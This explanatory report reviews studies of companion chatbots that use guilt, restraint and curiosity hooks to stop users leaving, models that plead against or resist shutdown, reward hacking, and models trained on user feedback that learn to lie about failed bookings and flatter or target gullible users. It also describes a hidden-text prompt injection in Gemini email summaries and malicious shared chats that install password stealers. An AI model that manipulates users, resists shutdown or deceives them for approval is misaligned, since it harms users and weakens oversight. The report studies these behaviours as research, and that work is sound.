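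People quote both 43 and 37 per cent as the overall share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply, because an earlier version of the abstract gave 43 and the latest gives 37. The five apps other than Flourish produced 374 manipulative replies to 1,000 goodbyes, or 37.4 per cent. The older figure matches the average of the four highest apps, so the earlier calculation may have left out Chai as well. With Flourish included, the share is 31 per cent of 1,200 goodbyes.

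If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often as people did in the first study, they would get a manipulative reply in roughly 4 to 9 per cent of their conversations. This estimate is rough because the two sets of apps barely overlap.

Simulated users sent the 1,200 messages that the abstract calls "real farewells"; only the replies were real. These users had no history with the app, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may get gentler or more desperate replies. The audit also had no human comparison. The most common tactic was a version of "leaving already?", which a host may well say to a guest, but it is much harder to think of an innocent human equivalent for restraint.

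### What the replies did to people who were leaving

To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. After that, participants could end the conversation by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't know this in advance.

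The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which other people read the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
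| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The abstract's claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14x" refers to the number of messages under the most effective tactic. That number rose from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of a little over 14 times the starting figure. This amounts to between three and four extra messages of about five words each, and 82 extra seconds. The multiple is large mainly because the baseline is close to zero, as with the 12.5-fold increase in disclosure that King's College London announced.

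Some of the rise also came from the wording itself. Jessie promised to say one more thing and then didn't say it, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to write again, while the neutral farewell closed the conversation. No group got an ordinary open reply, such as "Bye! What are you cooking tonight?", so the experiment can't show how much more effect the manipulation has than a plain question.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the neutral farewell with the fear-of-missing-out reply after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The manipulative reply worked about equally well after both. Its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the chatbot, though neither conversation was long enough to create much of one.

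### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After leaving, participants in the first experiment rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable it had seemed to continue. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much each feeling contributed to each tactic's effect. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. For all five tactics, anger was associated with more messages and more words but not more time, which is consistent with people sending a quick protest as they left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra engagement.

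In the five-and-15-minute experiment, measured curiosity seems to explain only a small part of the reply's effect. It accounted for six or seven seconds and about a quarter of a message, which is less than a tenth of the total effect if that was roughly the same as before. People may be bad at rating their own curiosity afterwards, or they may have typed "what is it?" as the natural answer to an unfinished sentence. Mediation analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers randomised the replies but not how curious people felt.

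None of the four scales measured politeness. The closest was the guilt scale, which covered whether people had felt like apologising to the chatbot. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user had written again after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. They classed 43 per cent of these users as polite, including one who told the chatbot "You take care of yourself too", and concluded that many people had kept talking out of politeness.

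That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Three-quarters of these users repeated that they were leaving, so many of the polite messages were probably just a second goodbye. Politeness was also most common after the replies that drew the fewest messages. More than half of the users were polite after the premature-exit and emotional-neglect replies, which drew about one message per participant, but only 22 per cent were polite after the fear-of-missing-out reply, which drew 3.6.

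Courtesy therefore probably led people to send one more message rather than stay much longer. That message does give the app another turn, in which it can plead again. But politeness mainly served to announce the departure, and that effect can't be measured here because the researchers made everyone say goodbye.

A different experiment could separate the sense of obligation from curiosity. Half the participants would see "before you go, there's one more thing" as a message from the chatbot, and the other half would see the same words in a plain notice from the app. Both versions should make people equally curious, but only the first comes from something that has been talking to them. If manners keep people from leaving, they should stay longer after the chatbot's message than after the notice.

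### What the company risks

In the reading experiment, 1,137 people each read one exchange from an invented app called Companiona. The restraint and emotional-neglect replies did the company the most damage, making readers much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The premature-exit reply did little harm, and the fear-of-missing-out reply did no detectable harm on any of these measures.

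The most effective tactic thus also drew the least blame for the company, at least on a first encounter. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation of this kind. Readers did rate all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they didn't hold this one against the company. De Freitas also reports that curiosity is less likely to hold people who perceive an intent to manipulate. People who got the same hook every night might come to blame the company, but no group saw it more than once. Until someone tests repeated exposure, lawmakers writing rules for companion apps have little reason to expect customers to punish companies for the subtler tactics.

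### Designed, learned or incidental

The audit shows what the apps replied but not why. An operator may have told the model to keep users talking, or training may have favoured clinging replies because users stayed longer after them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) takes the second possibility seriously and treats emotional tactics that stop a user from ending a relationship as a form of "social reward hacking", in which a system raises its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

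The reply may also be a by-product of the character. Language models learn from human writing, in which lovers and lonely people often beg others to stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that designing companions to be believable may encourage anxious, clinging behaviour. One case in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, by Chen and Hiniker (2026), fits this explanation. A 21-year-old woman tried to break up with a companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. It threatened suicide, which frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

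Flourish proves that a companion app can let people go. It doesn't prove that the other five chose not to.

With the operator's help, an assessor can narrow down the cause of manipulative replies by sending the same goodbyes to several versions of the product. If the replies stop when the operator removes its standing instructions, the instructions caused them. If they appear only in versions trained on users' reactions, the model probably learned them from that training. If the model produced them before that training and without the instructions, they more likely come from the text it was first trained on. Even a reply nobody intended becomes the operator's choice once someone has seen that it lengthens sessions and decided to keep it.

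The assessor should send goodbyes after both short and long conversations, and include accounts that are months old. The people who judge the replies shouldn't know which version wrote them. Some of the replies should come from human volunteers, as a baseline for how often an ordinary friend responds to a goodbye with something like "already?"

### Endless offers and requests for care

An assistant can also apply this kind of pressure at moments other than a goodbye. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, define the broader category as interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. They identify seven from interviews and diaries of people with AI partners, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own conversations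 with Character.ai personas. Two of the seven depend closely on everyday courtesy.

The first is endless coaxing. Hiniker and her co-authors found that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often praise the request, answer it, and then offer something more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. A shop assistant may similarly ask "anything else?", but lets the customer say no and leave. The chatbot makes a new offer after every answer, and each offer calls for a reply. Companion apps can be blunter. When one user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, the companion answered that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.

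Some of these offers are useful, and Hiniker and colleagues give examples of the pattern but don't measure how often it occurs or how it affects users. An operator could test whether the offers help users by switching them off for a random group. If those users finish their tasks just as well in fewer messages, the offers mostly served the operator. The operator doesn't need this test to judge an offer made after the user has said she is finished.

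The other pattern, soliciting care, presents the chatbot as if it had needs that the user should meet. One user's companion would interrupt a cheerful chat with "Don't abandon me". Sometimes she comforted it, and sometimes she pressed the button for a new reply, then felt bad for erasing what it had said.

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One young man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying, and added "How are you?" It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. The reply had turned a routine courtesy into a conversation about the companion's feelings. Another participant had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her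 "second-guess everything".

These accounts are the best evidence that some users feel an obligation to a chatbot, because the people involved describe feeling responsible for it. We can't tell from them how common the feeling is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. Still, the accounts help to explain why guilt had no effect in the experiment with Jessie, whom no participant had known for more than 15 minutes. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. A plea from such a companion may affect users far more than one from Jessie, and a one-off experiment would miss that effect.

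The same pressure can bring in money directly. One of the 16 had a companion that would "block" her after an argument, and she had to win it back. The messages she sent to make peace used up her free daily allowance, and then she had to pay for more.

### When a robot asks to stay on

Leaving a chat is a small decision. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) studied a related one, whether to switch off a robot. The 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. For some, the robot joked and talked about itself, while for others it stuck to the task. The experimenter then told them from another room that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao begged half of them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark.

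Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead not to be switched off, 13 left it on, as did one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off despite the plea took ten seconds on average to reach for the button, compared with just under five when the robot was silent.

People left the robot on about as often whether it had been chatty or businesslike beforehand. Those who heard the plea from the businesslike robot hesitated longer, for an average of 14 seconds compared with six. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden emotion clashed with the impression these participants had formed. A few very slow people may also have raised the average, as the times in that group varied enormously.

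Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they did so because they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will, which looks like obligation. But three said only that the choice had been theirs, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Nobody had a pressing reason to switch the robot off, so they lost nothing by giving in. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck in which a cat-like robot also begged for its life. In that experiment, a scientist stood by and insisted that participants switch it off, and everyone eventually did.

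No published study seems to have done the same with a chatbot. In the closest result, people to whom Jessie said "Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed 26 seconds longer than the neutral group, but they were only ending a chat. Other recent work tests the model instead of the person. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test of whether retrained language models resist being shut down. Some of its prompts tell the model to say goodbye before the power goes off, and its grading rules count playing on the user's guilt as resistance.

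A model could come to plead without being afraid. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that researchers have already observed language models avoiding shutdown, and that the usual explanation is instrumental, because a model can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. Training that rewarded long sessions could also teach a model to plead, if pleas happened to lengthen them.

If people responded to such a model as they did to Nao, about three in ten of those with a free choice would leave it running. They might lose an evening to a companion app, but if an agent is deleting the wrong files, even a ten-second hesitation allows many more deletions. The danger in that case may be smaller than the robot result suggests, because the user can see the damage and has a good reason to act. It may also be larger, because Nao had one fixed line, while a language model could tailor its plea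 to the user and try again if the first one failed.

Designers should have ordinary code carry out a command to stop at once, before the model can reply, so that stopping doesn't depend on the user's resolve. Otherwise, the software being told to stop handles the request itself, which is the same weakness as in the smart-speaker apps that said "goodbye" and went on listening.

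## Checking when users defer to an assistant and who can borrow its authority

A user who can easily leave an assistant may still do whatever it suggests while using it. A blunt user may also accept every answer, including those a courteous user might check, so an assessor has to judge deference by what users do with the answers, not by how polite they are.

### What people do with the answers

Shao and colleagues' study of Claude.ai, which found a deferential tone in 0.4 per cent of conversations, also recorded five ways users responded to the output: using it unchanged, asking for explanations, adapting it, criticising it and rejecting it. The researchers sorted tasks into four tiers by how easily someone could undo the outcome, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. Personal notes belong in the lowest tier and a regulatory filing in the highest.

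Users took the output unmodified in 21 per cent of the lowest-tier conversations and 13 per cent of the highest-tier ones. They adapted it in 46 per cent of conversations in the lowest tier, 60 per cent in the third and 52 per cent in the highest. They criticised it most often in the second tier, at 18 per cent, and the other shares imply a figure of at most 13 per cent in the highest. They asked for an explanation in 11 per cent of third-tier conversations and 21 per cent of highest-tier ones.

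Shao and colleagues present that rise as users scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. Both could be true of different people. Someone who asks Claude to explain a contract clause it wrote may be looking for mistakes, or she may just want to know what she is about to sign. Either way, the explanation isn't an independent check, because it comes from the model that wrote the clause.

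None of the five labels measures deference directly. A user who reads an answer carefully and finds nothing wrong gets the same label as one who never reads it, and either user may edit the text after closing the chat. A user can also rewrite a paragraph thoroughly and still leave a wrong date in it.

The definition of unmodified use covers a user who thanks Claude and leaves, but Shao and colleagues don't report how users' tone related to their use of the output. Users took the output unmodified in at least 13 per cent of conversations in every tier, while only 6 per cent of all conversations were polite or deferential. Courteous users therefore can't account for all the unmodified use, unless the tone label missed a great deal of courtesy.

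### Users who treat the model as an authority

A larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to look for people who had handed over their judgement. Its authors work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't match her values.

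A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives the rates of "severe" grades from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the model graded | What counted as severe | Share of conversations |
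|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Authority projection | The user openly submits to Claude's judgement | 1 in 3,900 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Authority projection is the closest of these to deference. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, although users most often cast it as an expert or mentor. The measured rate of severe authority projection is probably too high, because the second most common pattern in the 539 conversations the researchers examined was the reverse, with users making Claude call *them* "Master". Even that rate was only about a fifteenth of the rate of deferential tone in the later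 sample. The two studies used different labels, but the gap suggests that most people who write humbly haven't surrendered their judgement.

Because deference can be reasonable, as when patients defer to doctors, Sharma and colleagues ask whether it leads to false beliefs or to actions that the user wouldn't endorse. Signs of such actions appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and later regretted it. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, those with more authority projection were more likely to show signs of actual harm.

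Users who relied on Claude's scripts often accepted them with "perfect" or "I'll send this". In these conversations, quick agreement accompanied real deference, but someone who had checked every line could use the same words. Anthropic also stresses that these users asked Claude what to do and say, and Claude told them, so they were not passive victims.

The study covers one company's chatbot, and it examined each conversation separately. The 270 would not include users who regretted a message but never told Claude. The grading was fairly coarse. The model came within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, so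 an overall average would greatly understate the risk in a product built for personal advice.

### Whether a warm manner makes people follow advice

If social cues make people defer, an operator could increase deference by changing only the assistant's style. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers, so the facts were the same.

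When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm. The researchers present this as an effect of warmth on overreliance. But warmth increased agreement by almost as much when the chatbot was right, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. It also didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

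Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 82 people consulted a source other than AI for all six questions, and 63 never consulted one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Yazan and colleagues found no significant effect of warmth on checking, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that warmth cuts a person's odds of checking to a tenth or triples them.

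*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, describes a smaller experiment that measured how far people moved towards a chatbot's advice. In it, 108 people judged four moral dilemmas on a scale from 0 to 100 and could change their answers after hearing the chatbot's recommendation. Their "weight of advice" is the distance they moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the recommendation. Someone who starts at 40, hears a recommendation of 60 and ends at 50 scores 0.5.

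The average was 0.26 with a warm chatbot, 0.19 with a neutral one and 0.14 with one that spoke of "we" and "us". Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and with about 35 people in each group, the experiment could detect only a large effect. Participants also didn't rate the warm chatbot as warmer than the neutral one, so the experiment can't show what warmth does when people notice it. Oleksa found that people who were unsure of their first answer moved further with the warm chatbot than with the neutral one, but this came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

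Other results also give little reason to expect a uniform effect. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared panels of AI advisers with and without a human-like presentation and found no significant difference in how much people relied on them. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that people in every country sampled anthropomorphized a chatbot more when it was more human-like, but didn't trust it more in every country. An operator that tests a friendly style in one country therefore can't assume the result holds in another.

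Higher trust may not change behaviour either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ among the three groups. Measuring only trust would have overstated the chatbot's influence on that decision.

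### Advice that is wrong every time

Users can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran an experiment in which 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. All the students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

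On the fifth question, the model argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95 per cent of the students it had always advised correctly. Those it had misled four times in a row had learned something from its record, but 61 per cent of them still switched to its answer. The researchers had chosen a question each student felt unsure about, and estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

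Without feedback, participants learned nothing useful. Jones and colleagues report that a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and a consistently right one 38 per cent. Most users of real assistants are closer to this situation, since they ask about things they don't know and may never find out whether the answer was correct.

Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of styles, because the model may have flattered people who were already changing their minds. The students who saw the correct answers rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for the model's wrong advice, although the researchers had told it to mislead them. A user who spots a bad instruction that someone has planted may likewise mistake it for a glitch.

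### How an outsider borrows the assistant's standing

An outsider who gets text into an assistant's reply can exploit the trust people place in the assistant. In July 2025, a researcher working with 0din, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, described how this could happen with Gemini's email summaries. The attacker hides an instruction in an email, for example in white text on a white background. The recipient sees nothing odd, but Gemini reads the hidden text when she asks for a summary. It then adds a warning that someone has stolen her password and gives the attacker's phone number as the one to call for help.

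This is prompt injection, like the calendar attack triggered by thanks, but the assistant doesn't need to open a window or use any other tool, because the user takes the harmful step herself by making the call. She might have ignored the same warning from an unknown sender, but in the summary it seems to come from Google. The researcher was demonstrating the method, and Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using it against real people.

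Criminals have used a different method on real victims. Companies such as OpenAI let users publish a conversation as a page on the chatbot's own website. In December 2025, the security company Huntress reported that attackers had published ChatGPT and Grok conversations that looked like ordinary help with freeing up disk space on a Mac, and that people found them through Google. One step was to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac program that runs typed commands. The command installed software that steals passwords.

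The attackers didn't have to break into ChatGPT or Grok. A cautious reader who checked the web address would have found it genuine, but the address showed only where the conversation was stored, not who had steered it or why. The reader had never spoken to the chatbot herself, so she had no chance to thank it or feel she owed it anything. Both attacks depend on people doing what an assistant seems to recommend, not on courtesy.

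Agents that ask permission before acting can have the same problem, because people who see many requests tend to approve them out of habit.

### Testing how often users check

An assessor can measure deference by planting harmless errors in an assistant's answers and recording who catches them. For example, participants might plan a day trip with an assistant that gives the wrong departure time for only one train, with the correct timetable available in one click. In some tasks, the assistant should also make a harmless request unrelated to what the participant asked for, such as typing a code word into a box, to test whether people comply.

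Participants should all get the same answers, but some in a plain style, some in a warm one and some in a very confident one. Researchers can rewrite the answers to change the style but not the facts, as Yazan and colleagues did. A pilot should confirm that people notice the difference, since Oleksa's participants didn't. It may also reveal a style that backfires. When Oleksa's pilot chatbot refused to change its recommendation, participants moved away from its advice in about 27 per cent of trials, and one wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too".

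*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments with wrong AI answers, whose measures ranged from accepting the answer to asking follow-up questions. An assessor should record several responses separately: whether the participant opened the timetable before acting, whether she corrected the time, and whether she carried out the unnecessary request. Recording only whether she opened the page isn't enough, because visits to ordinary websites did not predict correct answers in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The assessor should also count checks of correct answers, to distinguish participants who check everything out of caution from those who check mainly the wrong answers because they noticed a problem.

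Participants should not learn whether they were right until the end, unless the real product gives its users that feedback. The assessor should avoid drawing attention to checking. Yazan and colleagues provided a search button, paid a bonus for accuracy and told participants that an extension was recording their visits, so participants probably checked more than they would at home. Afterwards, the assessor has to correct every planted error so that nobody leaves believing one.

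Many people seem to check either always or never, so adding people helps more than adding questions per person. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share who check takes about 390 people in each group. Results for people who know little about the topic should be reported separately, because uncertainty makes people easier to persuade.

To measure borrowed authority, the assessor can show the same harmless warning to three groups of users. One group sees it in the assistant's summary of an email, another in the email itself, and the third in a plain notice from the app. The warning links to a page that explains the test. If more people follow the link from the summary than from the email, the difference shows how much an attacker gains by getting the words into the assistant's reply. The assessor can also compare how often people follow identical instructions in a shared chat and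 in an anonymous forum post.

Finally, the assessor should label each participant's messages for courtesy and compare those labels with what the participant did. If polite and blunt users check equally often, an attacker who wants someone to follow a planted instruction gains nothing by targeting the polite ones.

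## Checking what a model learns from users' thanks and approval

If a developer trains a model on users' thanks, a user who thanks the assistant for a wrong answer may affect the answers other people get as well as her own. An assessor therefore has to check which answers people thank the assistant for and how training on those answers changes the model.

### How a courtesy becomes a score

The simplest signal is a thumbs-up button, but few people press it. Developers can also use software to label the user's next message as approval, complaint or neither. Or they can ignore what users say and record whether users keep talking or come back the following week (retention).

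Under these rules, the same courtesy can count for or against a reply. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes one rule that counts a reply as good if the user writes anything afterwards, and another that requires a next message of at least five words that doesn't sound negative. The woman who moved her dental appointment wrote "perfect, thanks so much", so the reply she was responding to passes the first rule but fails the second, because her message has only four words. The assistant's answer to her "bye" fails the first rule because she left without writing anything more.

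Whichever rule the developer chooses, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict its verdicts and supplies the score for reinforcement learning.

### An invented example

Suppose people ask an assistant to check a household budget that contains a mistake. Users thank the assistant for 8 per cent of accurate answers, which point out the mistake, and for 12 per cent of flattering answers, which praise the budget and miss the mistake. These figures are invented.

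The model starts by giving accurate and flattering answers equally often. In 2,000 conversations, users thank it for 80 accurate answers and 120 flattering ones. If the developer trains the next version to imitate only the answers that received thanks, 60 per cent of the training examples are flattering. If each version copies the proportions in its examples, flattering answers make up 69 per cent after two rounds and 88 per cent after five. Over those five rounds, the thanks rate rises from 10 to about 11.5 per cent, so the product appears to keep improving in the developer's figures.

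Real training usually combines several signals, which can hold this drift back. Thanks can also track accuracy, if users who spot the mistake that the flattering answer missed withhold their thanks. If half of them spot it, the flattering answer earns thanks 6 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the accurate one, so training favours the accurate answer. If only a quarter spot it, the flattering answer earns thanks 9 per cent of the time, and training favours it instead. The two rates are equal when a third of users spot the mistake.

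The model might also learn to point out the mistake in a flattering way. If users thank it for that 12 per cent of the time, this approach earns more thanks than either of the other answers as soon as any users notice errors. Training on thanks can therefore produce a pleasant, accurate assistant, but only if enough users can tell when it is wrong.

### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, followed these steps with real users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Their signal was the "Love" reaction, a heart that a user can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 got one. Users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, much as they might say thanks. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.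 That may only be because people who like the product both give more hearts and keep using it.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing the weight on predicted hearts but not the weights on helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The helpfulness scores in the table come from another model, which predicts the preferences of expert raters.

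| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7 per cent increase is less certain because it only just reaches statistical significance, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

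The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. It answered one greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting, and the version with the highest weight said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. A signal based on session length would probably have discouraged Meta's chatbot from saying goodbye too soon, but might have taught it to try to keep users from leaving, as some companion apps do.

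Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Hearts alone would therefore have done little to correct mistakes in pleasant answers, and the researchers treated them as useful mainly for tone.

### Learning whom to please

An earlier experiment tested a more dangerous case, in which users reward answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked. They repeated this with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

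In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about their harmful habits and rewarded it for encouraging those habits, and it learned to do so. The model also learned to nudge undecided users towards risky choices and to agree with extreme political views.

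The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when just 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and give the rest sensible advice. It could still single them out when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

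This model would look safe in most tests, because it scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but started talking users out of making the booking.

The experiment used simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly be like this, and in the experiment a small minority was enough to produce the bad behaviour.

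Later work suggests that a model treats certain users differently only if it can tell them apart. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a different small model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from zero to 50 per cent, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using the forum's verdicts as the standard.

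The original model cleared 34 per cent of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. Training without any validation-seeking users left that rate about the same. Each 10-point increase in their share raised the rate by three to four points. The model could still distinguish between people who were and weren't at fault, but it had become more likely to clear both. Asking for honesty barely helped. The rate rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

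When users' goals were visible during training, the model mostly targeted particular users, as in the 2024 experiment. It told at least 96 per cent of people who said they wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and was stricter with the others. A commercial assistant probably falls between this case and one where users' goals are hidden. It can't always tell what users want, but they reveal a good deal in conversation, and an assistant that remembers earlier chats has more information about them.

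### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

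OpenAI's account is more cautious than the common one, which blames thumbs-up buttons. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. Sycophancy also has other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models protected the user's "face", in Goffman's sense, far more than people did. In 48 per cent of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The same study found that the human preference datasets developers use for training reward this behaviour.

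The release decision is better evidence of how approval can mislead a company. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the users' reactions. Measuring whether people like a model can't show whether it has become sycophantic. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

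### How often people say thanks, and what they mean

To learn from ordinary conversations, a developer first has to find the feedback in them. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports a manual check of 223 English conversations, which found 101 pieces of explicit feedback in 77 of them. Only nine pieces were positive. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots. The model classed 17 per cent as negative, 1 per cent as positive and the rest as neither. Thanks is therefore rare, and the people who give it may not be typical.

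Users' approval can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they found users praising a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. Users also complain about correct refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on about 572 such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 examples. This raised their smaller reward model's accuracy on requests that an assistant should refuse from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests from 97 to 72 per cent. Even a few hundred labels can therefore greatly improve or reduce a model's accuracy.

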